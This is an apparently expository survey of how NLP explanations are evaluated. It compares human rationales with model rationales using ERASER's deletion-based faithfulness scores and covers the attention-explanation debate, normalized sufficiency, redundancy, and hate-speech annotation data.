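The losses add up to 1.42, so the score is 0.24. Deleting only the top 20% would have given 0.45, so averaged scores look low compared with scores from a single deletion. Sufficiency is computed the same way, but keeping the top tokens instead of deleting them.

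DeYoung and colleagues don't retrain the model after each deletion, so some of the lost confidence may come from the damage to the text. They also score ten random rankings, which helps because random deletion removes just as many words. Only the loss beyond the random score is evidence that the method found words that matter.

### High agreement, little influence

The experiment took one trained model per dataset and compared three ways of scoring the tokens: attention weights, gradients and LIME (Ribeiro and Singh, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*).

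LIME deletes random words from many copies of the text and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's confidence from the words that remain. Each word's weight in the formula is its importance score. In the invented review, suppose the classifier's confidence in "negative" is 0.92 with both "drags" and "dreadful" present, 0.84 without "dreadful", 0.86 without "drags" and 0.55 without either. Leave-one-out gives "dreadful" a score of only 0.08 and "drags" only 0.06, because either word alone keeps the confidence high. A linear formula fitted to all four cases gives them 0.195 and 0.175, because it also includes the effect of deleting each word when the other is missing.

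The real method gives more weight to copies close to the original and leaves most words with a weight of zero. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the method's scores also depend on which random copies it draws.

The table shows agreement with people (AUPRC) and comprehensiveness, averaged over the five deletions as above. Higher is better for both.

| Dataset | Agreement: attention | Agreement: LIME | Agreement: random | Compr.: attention | Compr.: LIME | Compr.: random |
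|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
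| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On clinical trial reports, attention weights highlighted human-marked passages far more often than any other method did. But deleting the tokens with the highest weights changed the model's confidence no more than deleting random ones. This fits the description of a plausible but unfaithful rationale, but the model was poor, with an F1 of 0.429 on a three-label task. Gradients had the highest comprehensiveness of any method, at only 0.046, so the model's confidence hardly depended on any small set of tokens. Its attention may have found the right passage while the rest of the network failed to interpret it.

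MultiRC is a better test because the model performed better on it, scoring 0.655. Attention agreed with people slightly more than LIME did (0.244 against 0.208), but deleting attention's top tokens lowered the model's confidence barely more than deleting random ones. Deleting LIME's top tokens lowered it about six times as much as deleting attention's.

The CoS-E results show why the random baseline matters. Attention's agreement score is much higher on CoS-E (0.606) than on MultiRC (0.244), but random rankings already score 0.594 on CoS-E, probably because the questions are short and people marked much of them. LIME's agreement on CoS-E is below random, but its comprehensiveness is three times that of random deletion, so it found words that mattered to the model and that people had mostly not marked.

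A method can also do well on both scores. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME did best on both. On film reviews, where the model was right about 97% of the time, attention scored well above random on both, though LIME was ahead on comprehensiveness. LIME leads there and elsewhere partly because it calculates its scores by deleting words, which is also how the test works.

### The dispute over attention

These results came out during a debate about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Many papers had presented the weights as explanations because a network computes them anyway and they make a readable heat map.

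Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should broadly agree with other importance measures, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on classification, question answering and natural language inference.

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two methods rank the words in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On posts from two sports newsgroups, τ was about 0.1 with either method. In a simpler network that averages the words without reading them in context, the τ with gradients on film reviews was 0.65. They suggest that agreement is lower in a recurrent network because it mixes each word with its neighbors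 before applying attention, so a high weight at the position of "waste" applies to a blend of "waste" and the words around it.

Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that leave the prediction the same. In a negative film review containing "what a waste of time", the network put much of its attention on "waste". They found a set of weights focused on "was" instead, and the network's output was still 0.01, where 0 means negative. A reader shown the second set of weights would attribute the same decision to a different word. The main exception was a task of finding diabetes in hospital records. A few telltale words decide the positive cases in that task, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

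Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a trained network computes its attention weights with parts learned together with the rest of the network, while Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parts and found new weights separately for each text, by shuffling or by computer search. An average film review has 179 words, which can be combined into one output in many ways. An explanation can also be useful without being the only possible one.

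They tested the weights in several ways:

- They forced the network to give every word equal weight. On news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was not needed there and the dataset couldn't settle the question. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They gave the weights to a simpler network that looks at each word on its own. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the weights from the recurrent network, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
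- They trained a complete second network to make the same predictions as the first with attention that was as different as possible. This worked on film reviews, where the second network had an F1 of 0.906 and clearly different weights. But when the simpler network used weights from such a rival, it scored only 0.700.

The rival weights therefore gave the right answers only inside the network that had learned to work with them, while the ordinary weights carried information about the words that another model could use. Wiegreffe and Pinter still cautioned against looking to attention weights for the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction. They wrote that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations.

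Jacovi and Goldberg trace part of the disagreement to the assumptions behind the tests. Jain and Wallace assume that similar decisions on one input should have similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models that always make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Both assumptions are questionable. Deletion tests also make a questionable assumption, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which is not true of "drags" and "dreadful".

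The argument over attention went on for years. In another 2019 experiment, summarized in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), setting the highest attention weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a paper that questioned why it matters whether attention is faithful when importance scores already exist. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side had conclusively proved its case. By 2026 the question had moved to language models that write text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) redirects 16% to 24% of a model's attention and checks whether its behavior changes as predicted, which is a more direct test than comparing rankings.

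ERASER had already made the yes-or-no question of whether attention is faithful less important for comparing models with people, because the degree of faithfulness varies by dataset. On film reviews, attention scores 0.417 for agreement with people and 0.129 for influence on the model, while random rankings score 0.259 and 0.058, so attention is somewhat faithful there. On MultiRC it is hardly faithful at all.

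### What a match or a mismatch shows

Because the two properties are separate, comparing a model rationale with a human one has four possible outcomes.

| Is the model rationale faithful? | Does it match the human evidence? | What follows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | On this text, the model relied on evidence that a person would use. |
| Yes | No | The model relied on something else, such as a shortcut, a valid cue that people overlook or evidence that the annotator didn't bother to mark. |
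| No | Yes | Nothing. The method found words that people like, and the model may have used others. |
| No | No | Nothing. The model may even have relied on the human evidence without the method finding it. |

Comparing a model's rationale with a person's is therefore informative only if the model's rationale is faithful. Even if a faithful rationale matches a person's, the model can combine the words differently. For example, a classifier might rely on "dreadful" in "the acting is anything but dreadful" and get the review wrong.

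A shortcut would show up in the second row, where a method judged only by agreement with people gets its worst score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this the pitfall of plausibility. When a model works in a way that people find strange, an accurate explanation of it gets a low score. This flaw in the measure stays hidden when the model works in a way that makes sense to people, because a faithful explanation then looks sensible too.

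The table applies to one rationale at a time, but ERASER reports averages over a whole dataset, which can hide which row the rationales belong in. Suppose that on half the reviews, a method returns exactly the words people marked, and deleting them doesn't change the model's probability for its prediction. On the other half, it returns none of the words people marked, and deleting the words it chose lowers that probability by 0.60. The method averages 0.50 for agreement and 0.30 for comprehensiveness. A second method would have the same averages if it scored 1 for agreement and 0.60 for comprehensiveness on half the reviews, and zero for both on the rest. None of the first method's rationales belong in the top row of the table, but half of the second method's do.

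Testing whether a model relies on the same evidence as people requires scoring both agreement with people and influence on the model for the same texts. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree, including for single inputs.

### Can human approval show faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should have no part in measuring faithfulness. They say people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, and they reject human rationales as the standard. A method should explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, but human rationales reflect what the model should have done. Their clearest example is a system trained on human-written explanations to produce similar ones. People will like what it writes, but nothing ensures that the text reflects how the model made its decision.

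One could reasonably object that agreement with people seems to be evidence about what the model uses, unless it comes from a bias in the method. Neither attention weights nor LIME scores in ERASER were designed to imitate people, and a method that has only the model and the text to work with is unlikely to coincidentally pick out the same 60 tokens as a person from a report of nearly 5,000.

ERASER's results allow a rough test of whether agreement with people predicts influence on the model. Among attention, gradients and LIME, attention agreed best with people on five datasets and LIME on the other two, FEVER and e-SNLI. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six datasets, and gradients had the highest on trial reports. The method that agreed best with people was therefore also the most influential on two datasets out of seven, about what choosing at random among the three would achieve.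 Seven datasets are few, and LIME's built-in advantage on deletion tests counts against attention. Still, there is no sign in these results that agreement with people predicts influence.

The trial reports also show where the objection goes wrong. The attention weights that scored 0.506 for agreement are part of the model, but the model's confidence did not depend on the words they pointed to. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that a model can contain information without using it. It requires a faithful score to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of intervening on the input or on the model's internal values.

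Other studies have found plausibility and faithfulness rising together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used GPT-4o to rate the plausibility of language models' free-text explanations. Models with higher ratings also tended to score higher on a faithfulness test based on their internal activity, though the sample was small. *LExT* (2025) compared models on medical questions. Llama and Gemma did well on both properties, but BioMistral gave highly plausible explanations that scored poorly on faithfulness.

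But the researchers could find these correlations only because they measured faithfulness separately. Without that measurement, no one could tell whether a new model is more like Llama or BioMistral. These correlations may also break down for systems that learn to please people. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training language models on human feedback may work against faithful explanations.

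One qualification to Jacovi and Goldberg's claim is that people can judge faithfulness when they know from another source what the model uses. If researchers plant an actor's name as a shortcut and confirm that swapping the name changes the predictions, anyone can see that a rationale without the name has missed something important. They are checking the rationale against a known cause, so they don't need to find the explanation convincing.

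In their later paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg add an ethical objection to making plausibility a goal. They argue that when a model is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes its error look less like an honest mistake and more like a lie.

### How researchers use the measures in 2025 and 2026

It is now standard to separate plausibility (agreement with people) from faithfulness (influence on the model). *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, organizes its discussion of evaluation around these two properties. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the distinction to tools that describe a model's internal activity in sentences. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" can be plausible but unfaithful. A tool's descriptions can also be faithful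 but implausible, if they are in a code that another network can decode but no person can read.

Two 2026 papers adapt the scores. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, which studies court judgments, uses versions that run from 0 to 1. *Disagreeing Rationales*, which studies hate speech, weakens each token in proportion to its importance score instead of deleting it, so it needs no cutoff.

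In *Learning to Explain* (2026), a language model instead of people wrote the reference rationales for a sentiment task and a grammar task, and two people checked some of them. Their agreement, corrected for chance as in kappa, was 0.84 for sentiment and 0.64 for grammar. Checking a proposed rationale is easier than marking one from scratch, so these numbers may overstate how well two people would agree if they marked the rationales themselves.

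The deletion scores are still widely used despite doubts about them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents sufficiency and comprehensiveness as measures of faithfulness but warns that different measures can rank the same explanations in opposite ways. Sun calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, since no one can observe a model's decision process directly and every test is indirect. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) uses matched deletions to compare the sentences that language models rank as important in classroom transcripts with those SHAP selects for smaller models.

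Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, used ERASER's scores to check evidence quoted by large language models. Given the plan of a clinical trial, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra predicted whether the trial would be completed or stopped early, and quoted up to five passages as evidence. Shen then deleted those passages, asked again and compared the change with the effect of deleting random passages of the same number and length:

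ratio = average change without the quoted passages / average change without random passages

A ratio of 1 means the quoted evidence mattered no more than random text. The ratio was 1.4 for deepseek-v4-flash, 1.2 for GPT-5.6-terra, and 2.6 for a simple classifier Shen built, in which each prediction is a sum of contributions from named medical concepts. When the models estimated how many participants a trial would enroll, all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9, so the classifier's advantage depended on the task.

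Shen's formula does not account for the direction of a change, so random fluctuations in a language model's answers count as an effect of deletion and could pull the formula's ratio toward 1. Such fluctuations can't explain the 37% of trial plans for which deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability after the passages it had quoted as evidence were deleted. Either those passages did not affect the predictions, or the rest of the plan contained enough evidence for the same answer.

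## Human rationales put through the deletion tests

Comparing a model's rationales with human ones requires a faithful method for extracting the model's. Researchers can run a more direct test without extraction: they delete the words that people marked, or keep only those words, and see how the model's output changes.

In 2020, Carton and colleagues ran the deletion tests on human rationales from six datasets. Four of them also belong to ERASER: the 2007 film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. The other two, WikiAttack and SST, contain short texts. WikiAttack consists of Wikipedia comments, some of them personal attacks, and 1,049 of the comments have human rationales. SST consists of film-review snippets of about 19 words. Nobody highlighted evidence in SST, but people had rated the sentiment of every phrase, and an algorithm picked as rationales the phrases with stronger sentiment than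 any smaller phrase inside them.

The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset. Logistic regression gives each word a weight, much like the 2007 SVM, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The other two were a recurrent network and RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate on every dataset, but on five of the six, human rationales were less sufficient for it than for the two simple classifiers, logistic regression and the random forest.

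This doesn't mean that the simple classifiers use evidence more like people do, because a weak classifier is often unsure and so has little confidence to lose. On SST, logistic regression often gave its prediction a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. If its confidence is 0.60 on the full snippet and 0.50 on a meaningless one, even a useless rationale lowers its confidence by only 0.10.

Comprehensiveness was very low for the simple classifiers and between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa. The scale ends at 1, but a two-label classifier whose confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.5, a pure guess, loses only 0.45. A score of 0.4 is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the model predicts when it has no evidence.

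The results also show a conflict between the two ways of judging a method. A method that returned exactly the words people marked would get these same scores on the deletion tests. To score better, it would have to choose different words, which would lower its agreement with people.

### Faults of the annotator, the model and the test

Carton and colleagues use four texts to illustrate several reasons a human rationale can score poorly. Their sufficiency scores are reversed, so the table shows them converted to ERASER's version, in which lower is better.

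| Text | What the annotator marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage about the album *No Way Out*, with the claim that it came out in 1997 (FEVER) | Text that leaves out the album's title | 0.995 | 0.224 |
| Comment with insults in two places (WikiAttack) | Only the first place | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| "A man sits on a couch" and "The man is laying down on the couch" (e-SNLI) | "sits" and "laying" | 0.998 | 0.999 |
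| "makes sense . have a good one ." (WikiAttack) | Nothing | 0.029 | 0.000 |

Carton and colleagues blame the annotator for the first two cases. The passage about the album says that "it" was released on July 1, 1997, but the marked text doesn't identify "it". A person would probably guess because the claim names the album, so the error is arguably partly the model's. The annotator of the insulting comment was told to mark every attack but missed one. The marked insult is enough for the prediction, but deleting it doesn't change the prediction because the unmarked one remains.

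The annotator of the couch sentences chose the right words, since the whole contradiction is between "sits" and "laying". Carton and colleagues attribute the bad sufficiency score to the model not having learned the rule a person would apply. The comprehensiveness score complicates this explanation, because the model's confidence collapsed when the two words were deleted. The model depended on them in the full sentences but couldn't use them on their own, perhaps only because two isolated words are an out-of-distribution input.

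In the last case, the test is at fault. When a comment contains no attack, annotators have nothing to mark as evidence, so the rationale is empty. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so the empty rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient. On average, annotators marked about 35% of the words in attacks and less than 5% in other comments, so this problem affects the whole class of comments without attacks.

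### Correcting for the empty text

Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring what the model does with no input, which gives them what they call the null difference:

null difference = confidence on the full text − confidence on an empty text

They then express both scores as shares of it. In terms of ERASER's definitions, their formulas come to:

normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

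normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

Negative differences count as zero, and the results stay between 0 and 1. Higher is better for both. A normalized sufficiency of 0 means the rationale is no more useful to the model than an empty text, and 1 means it is as useful as the full text.

In an invented example, a model that favors "no attack" reads a harmless comment with nothing marked and an attack with one insult marked.

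| | Harmless comment | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full text | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Confidence on an empty text | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Null difference | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Confidence on the rationale alone | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Confidence without the rationale | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Normalized sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.00 | 0.68 |
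| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.00 | 0.73 |

Before the correction, the empty rationale looks far more sufficient than the insult. Afterwards it scores zero, and the insult scores 0.70.

The correction had the same effect on the real WikiAttack comments, where rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text. It also removed a gap on FEVER, where deleting the evidence had hurt RoBERTa more when the label was "refutes" than when it was "supports", but only because the model leaned toward "supports" by default. A similar gap remained on the film reviews and MultiRC, so the model's default can't explain it. The correction also removed the weaker classifiers' apparent advantage on sufficiency.

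Dividing by the null difference can inflate scores when that difference is small. Logistic regression was so unsure on SST that its null differences were small, so human rationales got very high normalized comprehensiveness. In the example above, a loss of 0.02 on the harmless comment would count as 0.67. An empty text is also far from the training data, so the model's response to it may be arbitrary. Researchers also define "empty" differently. Carton and colleagues delete all the words, while *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), which adopts their normalized scores, replaces the input with zeros.

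The normalized scores can also change as a model trains. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores kept changing on some datasets. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness and accuracy peaked at different times. Two equally accurate versions of one model can therefore produce different scores for the same human rationales.

### Redundant words and words that only work together

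The unmarked insult is an example of redundancy, which can hide evidence completely from a deletion test. Suppose the invented film review now reads "The plot is dreadful and the acting is dreadful", and a classifier's confidence in "negative" is 0.92 if at least one "dreadful" remains and 0.50 if neither does. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so each has an importance of zero, although deleting both lowers the confidence by 0.42. If an annotator marks only one of them, the rationale's comprehensiveness is also zero.

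Carton and colleagues look for such patterns by deleting a random 5% of the words in the human rationale, then 10%, and so on up to 100%. They average the normalized scores over several trials at each step. Each deleted word moves from the rationale to the rest of the text. Sufficiency gets worse if the rationale needed the word, and comprehensiveness gets worse if the word can support the prediction from outside the rationale.

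The table shows what happens to three idealized two-word rationales when each loses one word at random. Both normalized scores start at 1.

| The two marked words | Average sufficiency after losing one | Average comprehensiveness after losing one |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either is enough | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Dependent: they only work together | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| One decisive word and one irrelevant word | 0.5 | 0.5 |

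When one of two redundant words returns from the rationale to the text, the word left in the rationale is still sufficient for the prediction, but the model can also make that prediction from the remaining text. The opposite happens with words that depend on each other. For example, "sits" alone doesn't contradict anything, but removing it from the text also removes the contradiction.

On the film reviews, SST and WikiAttack, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell fast, which suggests redundancy. This makes sense because reviewers and angry commenters repeat themselves. On e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell fast and comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly, which suggests dependence. Answering a MultiRC question requires information from two to four sentences. With only six datasets, Carton and colleagues can't tell whether these differences come from the tasks or from the instructions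 given to annotators.

The curves are less good at detecting irrelevant words. Carton and colleagues expect irrelevant words to make both curves fall slowly, and a rationale with no wasted words to make both fall fast. But if one word is decisive, deleting half the rationale at random removes that word half the time, however many irrelevant words surround it, so adding irrelevant words leaves the average curves unchanged. Their interpretation of FEVER is also inconsistent. Both curves fall fast, which their key lists as the sign of a brief rationale, but in the body of the paper they attribute the pattern to irrelevance.

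Redundancy is also a problem in tests of current models. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long documents with charts and tables. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark's official evidence is a chart on page 7, but the answer, 92%, also appears in the text of that page and twice on page 34. In one benchmark's test sample, 19.5% of questions had such a copy outside the official evidence.

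From the questions with a copy, the researchers took those a model had answered correctly and masked either the official evidence or every copy they had found. For comparison, the last column shows questions whose key fact appeared only in the official evidence.

| Model | Correct answers | Still correct, official evidence masked | Still correct, every copy masked | Still correct, single-location facts masked |
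|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Masking only the chart would suggest that most of these answers didn't depend on the evidence, which would be wrong for 41% to 56% of them. The samples are small, and a language model did the annotation, which two people checked on 60 questions. Many answers survived even after every copy found had been removed, especially with GPT-6.1 Sol. The model may have learned the answer in training, or the search may have missed some copies.

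Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions about evidence. Masking one passage tests whether that passage was necessary, and masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on it, but neither shows which copy the model read. Similarly, deleting both "dreadful"s from the review shows that the classifier relies on the word, but no pattern of deletions can show which occurrence it used.

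Finding redundant words requires testing them in combination. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) planted invented tokens in training data, including a pair in which either token alone decided the label. Scores that measure how words interact, averaged over many combinations of words, detected this redundancy, but a more elaborate statistical model did not.

### Does a model do better with only the human evidence?

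Sufficiency measures confidence, so it can't show whether a model that sees only the rationale still gets the right answer. Carton and colleagues therefore compared RoBERTa's accuracy in three settings: trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts and tested on rationales, and trained and tested on rationales. They expected accuracy to be highest with full texts, which include everything in the rationales.

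Human rationales improved accuracy in at least one of the two settings on four of the six datasets, all but SST and WikiAttack. These results could not have been predicted from the confidence scores. The rationales had a sufficiency of 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC, so they lowered the model's confidence on both. Without retraining, accuracy fell significantly on e-SNLI but rose on MultiRC. It also fell on SST, where sufficiency was almost the same as on MultiRC.

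A rationale can lower the model's confidence and still improve accuracy because sufficiency measures confidence in the label the model predicted from the full text, which may be wrong. If the model gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.80 and the rationale lowers its confidence in that answer to 0.30, the sufficiency score is a poor 0.50, but the model now gives the right answer.

The follow-up by Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, gives exact figures for BERT, trained on full texts only:

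| Dataset | Accuracy on full texts | Accuracy on human rationales alone |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% |

In one MultiRC passage, Susan calls all five of her friends to invite them to a party. The passage then describes the replies of the first through fifth friends. The question is whether Susan called five people. A select-then-predict model predicted "no" when it chose its own words. It predicted "yes" when given only the words a person had marked, because these left out distractions.

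Human rationales didn't always help. BERT answered 26% of the MultiRC questions wrong from the human rationale, and it would have answered 27% of these correctly from the full text. By these figures, human rationales corrected about 13 answers in every 100 and made about 7 wrong, which gives the net gain of about 6 points. Rationales kept their advantage over the full text until about 40% of their words were removed, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

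Training the model on rationales removes the disadvantage of being tested on unfamiliar fragments. After this training, RoBERTa's accuracy on rationales rose on four of the six datasets, most clearly on e-SNLI, and exceeded its accuracy on full texts on three of those four. BERT, trained on both full texts and rationales, reached almost 100% on e-SNLI rationales, which is suspiciously high because it scored 89.7% on the full sentences.

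The likely reason is that the highlighting itself gives away the label. Annotators of e-SNLI had different instructions for each label, and they marked nearly 40% of the words for "entailment" but 16% for "neutral". A model trained on the highlighted words can learn to infer the label from these patterns, much as a predictor can learn a selector's code. Carton, Kanoria and Tan conclude that testing a model without retraining underestimates how useful human rationales are, that testing a retrained one overestimates it, and that their actual usefulness is somewhere between the two estimates.

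The film reviews have a similar problem. Their annotators knew the label and highlighted only phrases that supported it, so the highlights from a negative review leave out any praise. A classifier that does better on these highlights benefits from the annotators' knowledge of the label.

Sufficiency also depends on the unmarked words, which is why Kamp and colleagues propose calling it "contextual impact". In their experiments, BERT's average score was positive across the tasks, so the surrounding words helped it. The newer ModernBERT's overall average was negative, meaning it was more confident with the human rationale alone.

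They had also expected models to do best on texts with highly sufficient rationales. Instead, predictions were generally better on the tenth of texts with the least sufficient rationales than on the tenth with the most sufficient. This may be partly because they measured confidence in the correct label, which is already low when a model gets a text wrong and so can't fall much further.

### When the tests disagree with each other

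Even without faults in the annotation or the baseline, deletion tests can contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third test called infidelity. Infidelity treats importance scores as predictions of how much the model's confidence will fall when parts of the input change:

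infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Their proof uses an invented model with four input features, which could be words. Its confidence is 1.00 on the full text, and deleting words 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The table compares three sets of importance scores for this prediction. The rationale is always the two words with the highest scores.

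| Explanation | Scores for words 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | words 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | words 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | words 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Explanation A scores better than C on infidelity but worse on comprehensiveness. A exactly predicts the effect of each single deletion, but when the model sees only A's two words, its confidence is just 0.05.

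Redundancy causes much of the trouble here. Deleting word 3 lowers the model's confidence by 0.10 and deleting word 4 lowers it by 0.05, but deleting both lowers it by 0.95, because each word can stand in for the other. A test that deletes one word at a time can't detect this. The model is otherwise normal, since adding a word never lowers its confidence. The example shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen with real classifiers.

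Shanklin and colleagues don't think one test must be the correct one. They advise choosing a test by what the explanation is for, and justifying three choices: which altered inputs to compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation describes the model accurately, but highlighting a phrase doesn't specify what is being claimed about the model. The claim could be that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough to support it, which sufficiency tests. Importance scores can also be read as forecasts, which infidelity tests.

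A developer who suspects a shortcut should test whether the prediction depends on the suspicious words. Someone who checks a decision by reading only the highlighted passages needs those passages to be sufficient.

Their main case is credit, where lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which assign each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile. Like the empty text in a deletion test, the reference profile affects the result. The researchers illustrate their method with a very favorable profile, but Shanklin and colleagues argue for one near the approval threshold, because the rejection notice should show applicants where they fell short.

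Factors that work together are harder to treat. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

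Ranking factors by what happens when each one is corrected alone would fix this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule for such cases. They argue that a lender that uses Shapley values has to explain why dividing up a joint effect should decide which reasons the applicant sees.

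## Hate speech and court judgments: when people disagree about the evidence

Comparing a model's evidence with human evidence is simple only if people mark the same words. The annotators of the 2007 film reviews agreed more on labels than on which phrases supported them, and ERASER's annotators agreed fairly well on most datasets. Agreement is weaker for hate speech and court judgments, so a model's evidence can match one person's but not another's.

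### Three annotators for every post

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and named any community it targeted. If most of them found a post hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. Some of these workers hadn't labeled the post themselves, so they were justifying other people's decisions. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens in such posts, and the average post had 23. The researchers excluded from their experiments the 919 posts for which all three workers chose different labels.

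Mathew and colleagues report agreement of 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. *Disagreeing Rationales* gives separate figures for the same data, 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights.

Mathew and colleagues averaged the workers' highlights for each post and trained the model's attention toward that average. For normal posts, which had no highlights, the target was equal attention to every word. The table compares models with and without this training. The model's rationale is the five tokens with the highest attention.

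| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with people (token F1) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 62.1% | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent network, trained on highlights | 62.9% | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | 69.0% | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 69.8% | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |

The most accurate model agreed with people less than ordinary BERT did, and had the worst sufficiency. Training on people's highlights made the recurrent network's attention agree with them more, but made BERT's agree less. When rationales were extracted with LIME instead of attention, the same training raised BERT's comprehensiveness from 0.436 to 0.500, so whether this training raises or lowers measured faithfulness depends on the extraction method.

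### Did highlights reduce reliance on words that name a group?

Hate speech classifiers often learn that a word like "gay" or "muslim" is itself a sign of hate. Mathew and colleagues tested for this with three bias scores. Each is the chance that a model rates a random toxic (hateful or offensive) post as more toxic than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores differ in whether the toxic post, the normal post or both mention a given community. Each score is averaged over ten communities, with the most weight on the communities that score lowest.

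In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on BERT with a different kind of training. They trained one of BERT's 144 attention heads to give more weight to the words that at least half of the annotators had marked.

| Posts compared | BERT, labels only | BERT, averaged highlights (Mathew and colleagues) | BERT, majority highlights (Eilertsen and colleagues) |
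|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic and normal posts that both mention the community | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.714 |
| Normal posts that mention it, toxic posts that don't | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
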